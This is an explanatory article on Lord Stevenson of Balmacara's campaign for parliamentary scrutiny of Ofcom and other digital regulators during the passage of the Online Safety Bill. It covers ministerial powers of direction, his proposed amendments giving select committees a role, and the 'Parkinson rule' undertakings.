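# Lord Stevenson of Balmacara on parliamentary oversight of digital regulators

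## The proposal for a joint committee and where it came from

Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour member of the House of Lords, has argued since 2021 that Parliament needs its own permanent way to oversee the regulators of online services, data and digital markets, chiefly Ofcom (the UK communications regulator), the Information Commissioner and the Competition and Markets Authority. He would prefer a joint committee, with members from both the Commons and the Lords. Stevenson worked on the Digital Economy Act 2017, sat on both of the committees that proposed such a body in December 2021, and returned to Labour's front bench for the Lords stages of the Online Safety Bill in 2023.

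### Codes, instruments and committees

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media platforms, search engines and other services that carry users' content to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and to take proportionate steps against both. Ofcom enforces these duties. It can demand information, audit a company and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It also writes codes of practice that recommend ways for services to meet their duties.

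Chris Philp, then the technology minister, explained in November 2021 that a company is bound by its duty rather than directly by the code (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). A company may meet the duty in another way, but must then satisfy Ofcom that its own measures are equivalent. Most companies will presumably find it easier to follow the code, so much of the law's practical content depends on what Ofcom puts in it.

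Ofcom consults on a draft code and sends it to the Secretary of State, who either lays it before Parliament or uses the power of direction to require Ofcom to change it first. The extent of that power was also disputed. A code that no minister has altered follows a form of the negative procedure, under which Ofcom may issue it unless either House votes against it within 40 days. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the minister Paul Scully promised that codes changed at a minister's direction would follow the affirmative procedure, which requires Parliament to vote in favour.

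The same two procedures govern most statutory instruments, the laws that ministers make under powers an Act grants them. Under either procedure, Parliament normally cannot amend the text. It can only accept or reject the whole, and it very rarely rejects it. By the time a text reaches Parliament, consultation and drafting are finished, so anyone who wants a different code or regulation has to influence it earlier.

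Select committees are the obvious place to do that. A select committee is a committee of one House that takes evidence and reports on a subject or department. Those in the Commons have a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records", so they can summon a regulator's chief executive, and a witness who refuses risks a finding of contempt. They cannot order a minister to attend, because ministers are members of one House or the other. They also cannot amend or block a code, or oblige the government to accept a recommendation, though by convention it replies to their reports. An ordinary joint committee would have the same limits. It would bring time, expertise and publicity, but the two Houses would keep the votes.

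### Oversight in pieces

The proposal predates Stevenson's involvement. In March 2019, the Lords Communications Committee recommended a joint committee on the digital environment in *Regulating in a digital world*, as a secondary part of its plan for a new Digital Authority. The Authority would co-ordinate the regulators and instruct them to deal with particular problems. It would report to Parliament every quarter and appear regularly before the joint committee to discuss whether regulators had the powers and resources they needed. According to a July 2022 House of Lords Library briefing, the government replied that creating a parliamentary committee was a question for Parliament.

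The same committee, by then called the Communications and Digital Committee, returned to the idea in July 2021 in *Free for All?*, its report on freedom of expression online. Stevenson had become a member, and he was acting chair when it questioned the digital minister Caroline Dinenage that May (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

The peers made their fullest case for a joint committee in *Digital regulation*, a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee dated 13 December 2021. Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that a company can introduce a new product in weeks or months, while changing legislation takes years. Andrew Murray, a law professor at the London School of Economics, doubted that Parliament could find time for a new Ofcom Bill every six months. Ministers wanted to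 address this by giving regulators broad powers and letting them fill in the detail. Under the draft Online Safety Bill, for instance, Ofcom would have wide freedom to decide what was a "reasonable" or "proportionate" effort by a platform, including its efforts to take free speech into account. Murray was wary of giving regulators that freedom without matching accountability.

The peers reviewed the existing committees and found that each covered part of the work of overseeing how a regulator used such discretion. Their own committee had to cover digital matters alongside the media and the creative industries. The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee followed one department. The Lords Industry and Regulators Committee had to consider every UK regulator, as well as industrial growth and skills. The Commons committees on business, home affairs and public accounts all touched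 on the subject, as did the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

Yet the problems involved more than one regulator. The peers argued that, to make people safer online, Ofcom's work on harmful content would need support from two others. The Competition and Markets Authority would need to use competition measures to let users leave an unsafe platform, and the Information Commissioner would need to regulate data effectively. Regulators' aims could also conflict. Encryption, for example, protects users' privacy but can make it harder to protect children.

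Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority had formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020 to deal with such cases, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. The forum was voluntary and could not direct its members. It also did not answer to Parliament as a body. Almond explained that each regulator answered separately for decisions they had taken jointly. The peers wanted to turn the forum into a statutory Digital Regulation Board, with a joint committee to scrutinise it. Match Group, a dating company that would fall under the new rules, supported parliamentary scrutiny of the forum, arguing that a joint committee could call the forum, its individual members and ministers before it.

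This evidence shows that no committee covered the whole field, but it does not prove that a new one would cover it well. A joint committee might have become one more body for Ofcom to appear before. The peers had anticipated this risk and invited the two Houses to fill the committee with people already serving on the relevant select committees, so that it would connect their existing work rather than compete with it.

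### The five functions

The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, the pre-legislative committee, published its report one day later, on 14 December 2021. The two Houses had set it up that July to examine the Bill in draft, and UK Parliament's membership record dates Stevenson's place on it from 22 July. Its members agreed that digital regulation needed dedicated oversight and recommended a permanent joint committee with five functions, which the UK government reproduced in its reply:

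1. To scrutinise the digital regulators and oversee the regulatory landscape, including the Cooperation Forum. The joint committee would ask how Ofcom and the others used their powers, and also how they worked together.
2. To scrutinise the Secretary of State's work on digital regulation. The same members would thus examine both the regulator and the minister with powers over it. A separate recommendation would have had them review the use of ministers' powers on national security, terrorism and child sexual abuse content.
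3. To review the codes of practice that Ofcom laid before Parliament and any legislation on digital regulation, including statutory instruments under the new Act. Specialists would then read closely the texts that each chamber can only accept or reject.
4. To consider new developments, such as new technologies, independent research and the testimony of whistleblowers. The pre-legislative committee had itself heard from Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee, and it wanted the law to protect people who brought evidence of non-compliance to Ofcom or to the joint committee.
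5. To help find solutions to continuing problems in digital regulation. This is the loosest of the five. An annual report would recommend changes with an eye to the future, and the definition of disinformation was to be an early subject.

The Lords committee's remit from the day before was much the same, though it mentioned secondary legislation without naming codes of practice. None of the five functions included a veto. The third matters most for Stevenson's later efforts to let committees see codes and regulations before they take effect.

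Both reports were collective work, so neither can be taken as a statement of Stevenson's own views. He was one of thirteen members of the Lords committee. He was present when ministers gave evidence to the pre-legislative committee on 4 November 2021, but it was the chair, the Conservative MP Damian Collins, who got the Secretary of State to talk about continuing scrutiny. The Conservative peer Lord Gilbert of Panteg then asked whether a joint committee might cover the whole digital field as well as the Bill.

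### The government's first answers

Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State, supported the idea when she gave evidence that day to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill. She said the draft already provided for an annual report from Ofcom, appearances before the DCMS Committee, and a review of the law after two to five years, but she did not think this was enough. She thought a joint committee would be best because it would draw on expertise from both Houses, and she offered the Joint Committee on Human Rights as a model. She had asked officials to find a way of writing the requirement into the Bill, though other ministers and the government's legal drafters had still to agree. She replied to Gilbert that the Bill could not provide for the wider remit, but that what the committee did once it existed would be "over to you".

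Four months later, in its written response of 17 March 2022, the UK government agreed that parliamentary oversight mattered and promised to support scrutiny that used the skills of both Houses. But it refused to legislate for a new committee through the Bill. It also opposed the idea of a joint committee on digital regulation, seeing "real risks of duplication" with committees "already well placed" to do the work. On whistleblowers, it agreed to protect disclosures to Ofcom but did not address disclosures to a joint committee. Asked to require Ofcom to report to Parliament within six months on its use of its audit powers, it said Ofcom could do so in its annual report, one of the mechanisms that Dorries had found insufficient.

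According to the law firm Wiggin, the Commons DCMS Committee had already rejected the proposal because it believed a joint committee would duplicate its own constitutional role and weaken scrutiny. A week after the government's refusal, Dorries seemed to reopen the question in the Commons chamber. Julian Knight, the DCMS Committee's chair, responded the same day in its *Committee calls for clarity on plans for new joint committee* (2022). He said the idea "should be dead in the water" and called it unnecessary and costly.

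Knight was defending his own committee's role, but he had some grounds for doing so. The committee had examined the draft Bill in detail, and the government had accepted eight of its key recommendations. However, its remit covered only one department, and the case for a joint committee rested on problems that involved several. The government's reply to the pre-legislative committee did not address that point or the suggestion of shared membership.

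Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the minister who later handled the Online Safety Bill in the Lords, softened the refusal slightly in the *Digital Regulation* debate of 21 July 2022. He said that a permanent joint committee was unnecessary but that the government remained "open-minded" about some additional scrutiny for that Bill in particular. Support for parliamentary oversight also came from outside Labour. In the *Freedom of Expression* debate of 27 October 2022, Gilbert called for continuing parliamentary scrutiny of all areas of digital regulation, and the Liberal Democrat Lord McNally strongly backed a joint committee.

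On 25 January 2023, a week before the Bill's Second Reading in the Lords, Scully and Parkinson appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, its Conservative chair, had been pressing them on ministers' powers over Ofcom. She asked why, if the government was uneasy about giving a regulator such novel powers, it had been "so quick to dismiss" a joint committee. Scully replied, "We have not been quick to dismiss anything," and talked about the need for a flexible Bill. The Liberal Democrat Lord Foster of Bath pointed out that the question had not been answered and asked it again. Scully said the matter had been debated before his time and that he was not sure.

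Parkinson, who took over, said the government was still open-minded but the existing committees were well placed to do the work, and "Statute cannot mandate Parliament to set up new committees." That last claim is doubtful, because the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which oversees the intelligence agencies, exists by statute, and Dorries had wanted to put a committee in this Bill. Nor was a statute necessary, since the two Houses had created the pre-legislative committee by passing motions. However, the minutes of the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill show that the Lords motion was moved on behalf of the Lord Privy Seal, a government minister. A government that disliked the idea could decline to bring such motions forward.

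Stevenson had left the Lords committee by then and took no part in the exchange. His first speeches on the Online Safety Bill were milder than the reports he had signed. At Second Reading on 1 February 2023, he did not ask for a joint committee. He saw no party divide on the issues and proposed that the parties agree improvements with as few votes as possible.

On 19 April, he opened the Bill's committee stage by moving an amendment to set out the purposes of the Act. He described it as one of the few recommendations of the pre-legislative committee that the government had yet to adopt. The joint committee was another. He said the amendment would send a clear message about the trust that Parliament was placing in Ofcom. He wanted clear objectives, precise duties on companies and robust powers for the regulator, followed by "a continuing role for Parliament", which he left for later debates.

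## Online Safety Bill: the minister's power to direct Ofcom

On 23 May 2023, the eighth day of the Bill's committee stage, Stevenson opened a debate on ministers' powers. Two Lords committees had called for changes to the relevant clauses, and a third had noted the problem. Some of his amendments would have given select committees a part in approving codes. The others dealt with four clauses that let the Secretary of State steer Ofcom. He warned that he would return to the subject at Report, the Bill's next stage, unless the government changed its position significantly.

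### The four clauses

Clause 39 let the Secretary of State direct Ofcom for "reasons of public policy". For the codes on terrorism and on child sexual exploitation and abuse, it added national security and public safety as grounds. Damian Collins, who had chaired the pre-legislative committee before becoming the minister for the Bill, defended the clause in the Commons in July 2022. Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation whose work Stevenson drew on, reproduces Collins's speech in its March 2023 briefing. Collins said that a code was fixed once Parliament had approved it, and that a minister might want to act if a draft gave technology companies "too easy a ride", which means a direction could toughen a code as well as weaken it.

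Clause 153 would let the Secretary of State issue a statement of strategic priorities for online safety. Ofcom would have to "have regard" to the statement, meaning consider it without being bound by it. The minister would have to consult Ofcom first, and the statement would go through the negative procedure.

Clause 156 let the Secretary of State direct Ofcom in "special circumstances", when there were reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat to national security or to public health or safety. The Secretary of State could direct Ofcom to prioritise particular objectives in its media literacy work, and could also have it issue a notice requiring a company to state publicly what it was doing about the threat. In *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill*, written for Carnegie UK, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) objected that the threat did not have to be serious, that directions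 had no time limit, and that a notice could single out one company.

Clause 157 allowed the Secretary of State to issue guidance about how Ofcom carried out its functions under the Act. The minister could issue it only once every three years and had to lay it before Parliament, but neither House would vote on it. Ofcom again only had to have regard to the guidance. Woods and colleagues still thought this a real burden, because Ofcom would have to consider in every area of its work whether the guidance applied.

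Stevenson wanted to delete clauses 153, 156 and 157 and rewrite clause 39. He went further than the Carnegie team on clause 153, as they did not object to ministers setting priorities every five years.

### How a code could stall

Peers' main worry about clause 39 was that the minister could repeatedly direct Ofcom to modify a draft code, which they called "infinite ping-pong". Ofcom would have to comply with each direction and send back a new version, and the minister could then issue another direction. The duty to lay the code before Parliament arose only when the minister was satisfied that it needed no further changes. Until then, Parliament had nothing to vote on and the minister did not have to publish the directions.

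Carnegie UK pointed out that a minister could use this process to wear Ofcom down. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, added in the Report-stage debate of 12 July 2023 that delay can itself decide a dispute, because the existing position continues until it is resolved.

Paul Scully had been asked about this at the Lords committee hearing in January. "Theoretically, that is possible; in practice, we do not expect that to happen," he replied. He thought publicity would deter any minister from making private deals. The Labour peer Lord Lipsey was not persuaded, arguing that the minister alone would judge whether the circumstances were exceptional and that Parliament would hear of it too late to matter.

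### The argument from independence

Stevenson argued that ministers had no equivalent power in broadcasting and that the press was not regulated in that way. He also said that the UK had signed a Council of Europe statement on the subject in April 2022.

Broadcasting is the most telling comparison because Ofcom regulates both fields. Woods and colleagues noted that the Communications Act 2003 lets ministers direct Ofcom on radio spectrum and networks but not on its regulation of broadcast content. According to Carnegie UK, the government dealt with the broadcaster Russia Today, a question of national security, through public correspondence with Ofcom, without needing a direction. Section 336 of the 2003 Act does let the Secretary of State have Ofcom order broadcasters to leave out specified material, but it does not let a minister rewrite Ofcom's broadcasting code.

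The comparison with the press is weaker because newspapers largely regulate themselves, so there is no statutory code for a minister to change. This is evidence of a tradition of keeping ministers away from decisions about speech, but it offers little guidance on how a minister should deal with a regulator that Parliament has put in charge of those decisions.

Stevenson asked Lord Parkinson whether the government stood by the Council of Europe statement that "media and communication governance should be independent and impartial". Parkinson said that the government recognised the importance of regulatory independence and therefore planned to narrow clause 39. The principle is too general to settle which powers a minister may hold, but because of it the government had to explain why it needed this one.

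In the same committee-stage debate, Baroness Stowell, the Lords committee's chair, made the more practical argument that ministerial interference would reduce Ofcom's authority over technology companies, which the Bill was meant to make answerable to the public. Ofcom had also suggested that the "public policy" ground might weaken the regime, and Carnegie UK explained the legal risk: if Ofcom had based a draft on evidence, a change imposed for policy reasons could look irrational in court.

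The Conservative peer Lord Moylan took the opposite view of accountability, arguing at Report that the Secretary of State answered to voters and Ofcom did not. He asked whom the public could complain to if Ofcom's decisions forced Wikipedia to close some of its smaller-language sites. Baroness Harding, another Conservative, replied that ministers do not take every decision in other technical areas of health and safety. That is a fair answer on expertise, but it does not settle Moylan's question about complaints. Stevenson's answer was that Parliament should hold Ofcom to account, so his case for limiting ministers depended on Parliament having a way to do it. He admitted on 23 May that Parliament's place in the structure was "still eluding us a little".

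### Letters in place of directions

Stevenson's Amendment 119, which he tabled alone, would have replaced clause 39 (UK Parliament, *Eighth Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2023). Under it, the Secretary of State could write to Ofcom with observations on a code it was preparing, but would have to publish the letter within a week. Ofcom would have to give the letter due regard but would not have to obey it. When it submitted the code, Ofcom would publish an explanation of how it had taken the letter into account. Ministers could still try to influence a code, but only in public, and they could not send back a finished draft.

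The amendment made no exception for secret information, so a minister who wanted to pass on advice from the security services would have had to publish the letter or find another channel. It also kept no power of direction for emergencies, although Stevenson said in his speech that directions might be acceptable in exceptional circumstances.

Stowell had tabled a more limited scheme with her committee's support, and Stevenson signed all six of its amendments to clauses 39 and 40. Amendments 113 to 115 would have removed the "public policy" ground and turned the remaining directions into letters to which Ofcom must have regard. Amendments 117 and 118 would have limited the minister and Ofcom to two exchanges of letters, after which the minister would have had to lay the code before Parliament. Amendment 120 would have required Parliament to approve any code that had been through this process.

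Both schemes would have ended binding directions on codes. Stevenson's allowed any number of letters on any subject but required prompt publication. Stowell's capped their number and confined them to security and child safety. She would have kept clause 156 so that the government would not be "left toothless" in an emergency, and she accepted that ministers could set strategic priorities. Her Amendment 257 would have removed from clause 157 only the power to issue guidance on Ofcom's functions under the Act.

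### Parkinson's defence

In his reply on 23 May, Parkinson said a code might need to reflect matters outside Ofcom's remit, such as advice from the security services that Ofcom could not see. He also said the government must be able to act quickly, and that the powers had precedents in the Communications Act and in the law on social housing. He added that guidance and strategic priorities would help the regime keep up with new technology.

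Stevenson accepted the strongest example, national security. In closing, he said there was clearly a need for directions in cases of "national security et cetera", "but it is the 'et cetera' that ...". The argument that ministers might need to act quickly was less convincing for clause 39, because a direction delays a draft by sending it back to Ofcom. It made more sense for clause 156, and for terrorism codes that might need urgent changes. Parkinson used it to oppose Amendment 120, noting that the negative procedure applied only to terrorism and child abuse codes changed for reasons of national security or public safety. Other codes changed by direction already needed a vote.

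The "et cetera" mattered because Nadine Dorries had promised in July 2022 that the government would confine the power to exceptional circumstances and replace "public policy" with a list: national security, public safety, public health, international relations and obligations, economic policy, and "burden to business". Stowell's committee called this change "cosmetic and inadequate", and Stowell told the House that almost anything could fall within the list.

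Harding asked Parkinson whether he still intended to include economic reasons. He replied that economic policy was the government's business rather than Ofcom's, and that a direction could be justified if a code threatened serious and disproportionate harm to livelihoods or the wider economy. His answer confirmed the objection, because nearly every safety measure costs companies money, and a minister under pressure from them could usually find an economic reason to intervene. The burden on business was also within Ofcom's remit, since Ofcom must assess the impact of its codes, including on small businesses, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* (2026) later explained.

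Stevenson welcomed Parkinson's change of tone but complained that Parkinson had then "systematically and rather depressingly shut off just about everything" they might have discussed.

### The changes before Royal Assent

The government's own amendments, 134 to 138, came before the House on 12 July. They removed "public policy" as a ground for directing Ofcom and dropped economic policy and the burden on business. The remaining grounds were national security, public safety, public health, relations with other governments and the UK's international obligations, and most directions would need exceptional reasons. Amendment 138 required the minister to publish a direction when making it, unless publication would harm national security, public safety or foreign relations. Stevenson had not got rid of directions, but he backed this much narrower version of them. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled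 List of Amendments* (2023) has his name beside Parkinson's on 134, 137 and 138.

Most of the remaining disagreement was about the exception that allowed a direction to go unpublished. The Liberal Democrat Lord Allan of Hallam said that the reasons for keeping a direction secret were much the same as the reasons for making one, so secrecy might become normal. He asked for an example of a direction that would be exceptional but safe to publish. Parkinson pointed to economic policy and business burdens, which were grounds he was removing, and admitted that "a concrete example evades me this afternoon".

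Stowell tabled four amendments to deal with the remaining problems, and Stevenson signed them all. Parkinson accepted the aim of amendments 139 and 140, which would have ensured that Parliament at least learned that a direction existed. He rejected 144 and 145, which would have limited repeat directions to the minimum needed to achieve the original aim, arguing that each new direction would have to pass the same high test. Stowell answered that the test mattered when a minister first intervened but would do little to limit the exchanges that followed. Her argument was stronger, because the minister applied the test.

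At Third Reading on 6 September, the government added the promised duty to inform Parliament. Stowell said in the debate that the changes as a package met her committee's concerns, though she would still have liked a limit on the number of exchanges. The powers in clauses 153, 156 and 157 also stayed in the bill, and are now in sections 172, 175 and 176 of the Act. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones had proposed removing clauses 156 and 157.

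### Section 44 and its use

Section 44 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets different tests for different codes. The procedure in the last column comes from amendments that the Lords made to the next clause at Report stage.

| Draft code | Grounds for a direction | Exceptional reasons needed? | Procedure in Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Compliance with an international obligation | No | Affirmative |
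| Terrorism or child sexual abuse | National security or public safety | No | Negative |
| Terrorism or child sexual abuse | Public health or relations with another government | Yes | Affirmative |
| All others | Any of the four grounds in the two rows above | Yes | Affirmative |

If Ofcom submits a terrorism or child sexual abuse code after reviewing an existing one, the minister may issue a direction only for reasons of national security or public safety. A direction cannot require Ofcom to include a particular measure in a code. The minister must publish the direction and lay it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. If doing so would harm national security, public safety or foreign relations, the minister must instead disclose that a direction exists, what kind of code it concerns and why it remains secret.

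The Secretary of State may still give "one or more further directions" and still need not lay the code until satisfied with it. A minister can therefore delay a code for as long as the grounds apply, but can no longer do so without Parliament knowing.

No evidence has emerged that a minister has used section 44, though the record for 2026 is incomplete. The government must report each year on its use of its powers under the Act. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Communications Act 2003: Fourteenth report on the Secretary of State's functions* (2026) covers the year to 19 December 2025. It records that ministers laid Ofcom's draft children's codes before Parliament in April 2025, but lists no direction on those or any other code. Ministers did use the power that began as clause 153 to issue a statement of strategic priorities, which took effect on 2 July 2025.

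In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that services use image-matching software to stop people from repeatedly uploading intimate images without consent, and in May 2026 it published its decision to add the measure to its codes. It had brought the decision forward after the Prime Minister publicly promised rapid action in February. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the Secretary of State had considered the draft and did not intend to issue a direction. The government had therefore influenced Ofcom's timetable publicly and without an order, which is close to what Stevenson had proposed in Amendment 119. Ofcom planned to decide on the rest of its proposed code changes in autumn 2026, and it is not yet known whether ministers directed any changes to those.

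## Online Safety Bill: a role for committees and the Parkinson rule

In the debate of 23 May 2023, Stevenson also proposed that select committees examine Ofcom's codes and ministers' regulations before they took effect. Limiting the minister's power of direction would not by itself give Parliament more of a say. He did not get the proposal into the Bill, and in July he settled for two promises from Lord Parkinson, which Stevenson named the Parkinson rule.

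### A skeleton Bill

Stevenson told the House on 23 May that the Online Safety Bill was a "skeleton Bill", one that gives ministers powers and leaves much of the substance to later regulations. Ministers would use regulations to specify which kinds of content were harmful to children. They could also change the duties on fraudulent advertising, the exemptions from the regime, and the lists of terrorism, child abuse and other priority offences.

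Ministers would also set the thresholds for category 1, the group of services with the heaviest duties, by statutory instrument. Two days later, peers argued that this category should include small websites that promote suicide. Stevenson asked Parkinson whether a service could be riskier than some category 1 companies and still avoid the extra duties because it fell below the thresholds. Parkinson did not deny it, but replied that the Bill treated illegal content and harm to children as the greatest risks and left adults to decide what legal content they saw.

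Stevenson did not think the affirmative and negative procedures were adequate for decisions of this size. Later in the same speech he said that approval had often been "merely a rubber-stamping" of significant changes in policy.

He argued that select committee members could do better because they built up knowledge of a subject, but they had no particular role in the approval procedures. He wanted their expertise "grafted on" to those procedures. He also hoped that committees would help anticipate the changes that new technology would require, and he thought the method might suit other bills.

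### Amendments 110 and 290

Amendment 110, which Lord Clement-Jones also signed, dealt with codes of practice. It would have replaced most of clause 38 with a new procedure, set out in UK Parliament's list of amendments:

1. On receiving a draft code from Ofcom, the Secretary of State would confirm its arrival in a statement and lay the draft before Parliament.
2. The Secretary of State would consult the devolved authorities and assess the likely effects on human rights and equalities, freedom of expression, employment, children and vulnerable adults.
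3. Any select committee that its House had charged with the task would consider the draft and the assessments, then report.
4. That House would debate the report, or six weeks would pass from the day the committee reported.
5. The Secretary of State could then make regulations giving effect to the code, after resolving any issues that a devolved authority had raised or telling Parliament how the government would respond to them.

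The last step of Amendment 110 was awkward because it relied on regulations made by a minister, whereas under the Bill Ofcom issued the codes itself. The amendment would have given the Secretary of State a new task in a process where Stevenson otherwise wanted to limit ministers' role.

Amendment 290, which Stevenson tabled alone, applied the committee stage to regulations. It listed six powers, including those over content harmful to children, fraudulent advertising, exemptions, priority offences and the category thresholds. The minister would have to give the committee the draft regulations and an impact assessment. As with codes, the minister could not go ahead until the committee had reported and either the House had debated the report or six weeks had passed.

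The amendment also covered directions to Ofcom, so it would have provided a check if Stevenson failed to remove clause 39. But its wording did not suit directions, because it required the committee to consider draft regulations and an impact assessment, and a direction need not come with either.

Suppose a minister sends draft regulations to a committee, which reports after eight weeks. If the House debates the report in the ninth week, the minister can then make the regulations. If there is no debate, the minister must wait until six weeks after the report, or 14 weeks in all. The minister does not have to change the draft whether the report is hostile or friendly, so the committee can gain time and publicity but cannot veto the regulations.

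However, the text set no deadline for the report. A committee that took 26 weeks could delay regulations for 32 weeks, and one that never reported could delay them indefinitely. If both Houses gave committees the task, the minister would have to wait for the slower one. Stevenson and Clement-Jones again set no deadline in Amendment 286, which would have required a similar committee stage for regulations on virtual worlds such as the metaverse.

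The condition also applied only to a committee "charged by the relevant House" with scrutinising such regulations. If neither House had given a committee that task, the minister would not have had to wait. The wording could therefore have led to endless delay or to no scrutiny, depending on what the Houses and their committees did.

### Delay and duplication

Parkinson replied on 23 May that Amendment 290 would in effect add extra committees to the secondary legislation process. He warned that this "open-ended" process could delay a law that peers wanted in force quickly. He was right that the drafting was open-ended. Ofcom planned to publish draft codes on illegal content that autumn and on children's safety the following summer, so Amendment 110 would have applied to the first and most urgent codes.

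Stevenson had conceded in his opening speech that his proposal was "a major step" and might slow down an already complex process. He suggested introducing it in stages. For example, the first codes could have followed the ordinary procedure, with committees examining only later changes. A deadline for committee reports would have dealt with the remaining risk of indefinite delay.

Parkinson also argued that Ofcom's annual report and its appearances before select committees were enough. Established committees could already choose to examine any part of the regime, he said, and "I do not think they need a Parkinson rule to do that." Committees did have that freedom, but they cannot examine draft regulations they have not seen, and the minister decides when to release them. An annual report usually comes too late to affect a draft.

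Baroness Stowell's objections carried more weight because she shared Stevenson's aim. At Second Reading, she had asked the government to reconsider a joint committee, saying that fragmented oversight by a range of committees would not be good enough. But on 23 May she described the procedures in Amendments 110 and 290 as "potentially too cumbersome" and likely to cause delay. She also wanted to avoid duplication, since her own committee, the new Commons committee for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and perhaps others would all help oversee Ofcom.

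Parkinson quoted Stowell's warning about fragmentation and duplication just before repeating that the government would not legislate for a new committee. Stowell, however, saw fragmentation as a reason to have one. Her warning was still an argument against Stevenson's amendments, under which a committee in each House might examine the same draft separately.

The scale of the extra work is harder to judge. Carnegie UK's *OSB HL Bill 151 (amended in Committee)* (2023) lists all the powers the Bill gave the Secretary of State and describes many as minor or necessary. A committee stage for every power would have been excessive. Stevenson chose only six powers to make regulations, along with directions, but some of those regulations could still have been routine updates.

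A joint committee would have kept two committees from doing the same work, but the Commons showed little interest in one. In the Commons debate of 5 December 2022, the Conservative MP Dame Maria Miller suggested a special committee, potentially of both Houses, to keep online safety under constant review. Julian Knight, who had already opposed the idea as chair of the DCMS Committee, now objected to the precedent. He said the whips, who manage the parties in Parliament, would appoint any committee created by a bill, "so we might as well forget about the Select Committee system."

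Knight worried that members chosen by party managers might be less willing to challenge ministers. That concern did not apply to Amendments 110 and 290, which left each House to decide which committee did the work.

By July, Stevenson had given up trying to specify a committee in statute. He accepted that it was "not appropriate for primary legislation to dictate" how Parliament should offer its advice. The Houses could set up a specialist committee if they wished, but the existing committees would be enough.

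Clement-Jones was less willing to let the government rely on this point. In the Report-stage debate of 19 July 2023, he called the distinction between a decision of Parliament and a decision of the government "very fine". He argued that because the government in a sense controlled the legislature, it could bring about a committee without legislation, and "a nod from the Minister" would be enough. This was a good answer to Parkinson's constitutional argument, but he overstated what a minister's approval could achieve. A joint committee needs the agreement of both Houses, and some of the resistance in the Commons came from a select committee chair rather than from ministers.

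### The Grimstone rule

On 19 July, Stevenson admitted to a "blatant attempt" to obtain an online safety version of the Grimstone rule. Lord Grimstone was the investment minister when the Trade Bill was before Parliament and the UK had begun negotiating its own trade deals after Brexit. According to the Institute of Export & International Trade's *Committee calls for greater parliamentary scrutiny of the government's post-Brexit trade deals*, Grimstone wanted to reassure members that they could debate all trade deals before ratification.

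The promise mattered because the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Parliament only 21 days to debate and vote on a treaty. Stevenson had helped press for better scrutiny of trade deals. In the Trade Bill debate of 23 February 2021, he welcomed "the Grimstone rule—if that is what we are to call it" as a way to work through a process for considering future agreements. He added that the issue would not go away.

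But the government denied that Grimstone's statement amounted to a rule. The Lords International Agreements Committee asked for a consolidated record of ministers' promises, and complained that the government's first reply had not engaged with its key recommendations. UK Parliament's *Government agrees to record trade commitments* (2022) reports that ministers agreed in March 2022 to set out their commitments in an exchange of letters. The committee welcomed the result that May and thanked Grimstone for his part in it.

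The name was still in use in November 2025, when a speaker in a Lords debate referred to "the famous Grimstone rule". But in a debate on treaty scrutiny in March 2026, peers heard that extra time to consider trade deals was still a government concession. The precedent suggests that an oral promise can last for years, especially if a committee gets it in writing, without becoming a legal right.

Lord Hope of Craighead, a crossbench peer and former judge, offered a second precedent in the debate of 19 July. He had sought more parliamentary scrutiny in the bill on retained EU law, the European legislation the UK had kept after Brexit. His amendments failed, but on the last day the minister, Lord Callanan, gave assurances about scrutiny through committees. Hope did not think the case was an exact match, but he supported Stevenson's amendment in principle.

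### The bargain of 19 July 2023

Amendment 239 repeated Amendment 290 almost word for word, with new clause numbers. It covered the same six powers and directions to Ofcom, but left out codes of practice that no minister had sought to change. One of the six powers had become less important by then, because the government had agreed that the Bill would list the main kinds of content harmful to children. Ministers kept the power to amend that list by regulations.

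Stevenson said at the outset that he would not put the amendment to a vote. He had already discussed it with Parkinson and his officials, and he wanted Parkinson to make commitments in the chamber. He said the Bill already required the government to consult on six subjects: Ofcom's fees, the category thresholds, reports to the National Crime Agency, strategic priorities, "super-complaints" and the later review of the Act. He asked ministers to encourage committees to respond to those consultations. He also wanted committees to look closely at draft codes, regulations and directions before the formal procedures began.

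Several peers supported greater scrutiny. Baroness Fox of Buckley, who often disagreed with Stevenson on the Bill, said Parliament should watch for unintended consequences. She feared that age checks might invade adults' privacy and that Ofcom might become the country's most powerful regulator.

Stowell did not support the amendment because she still found it too burdensome and likely to delay implementation. She also noted that the Commons lacked appetite for a joint committee. But she did not want to give up on the idea. She thought Parliament should oversee regulators at a strategic level rather than examine their operational decisions, and she promised to speak to the chairs of the relevant Commons committees.

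Parkinson rejected Amendment 239 because he did not want to depart from established practice on regulations. Instead, he gave two undertakings, recorded in Hansard for 19 July:

1. Where the Bill required the government to consult, it would tell the relevant committees that the consultation was open, so that they had "every chance to play a part".
2. "Where possible", the government would share draft statutory instruments directly with the relevant committees before formally laying them before Parliament.

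He further qualified the second promise by saying that the government would decide the timing case by case, according to what was "appropriate and reasonably practical". Committees could decide how to use what they received, but their involvement would not add another approval stage.

Stevenson withdrew the amendment. He described the promise about consultations as "a very good start", and said that showing committees draft regulations early was "exactly where I wanted to be on this". He would also have found it difficult to win a vote without Stowell, and forcing one would have gone against his effort to improve the Bill by agreement. Parkinson proposed the name "Parkinson-Stevenson rule", joking that people would forget the longer name more quickly, but Stevenson kept the shorter one.

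### The undertakings compared with the amendment

| | Amendment 239 | Telling committees about consultations | Sharing draft instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A House must charge a committee, and the minister must supply the draft and an impact assessment | The government | The government |
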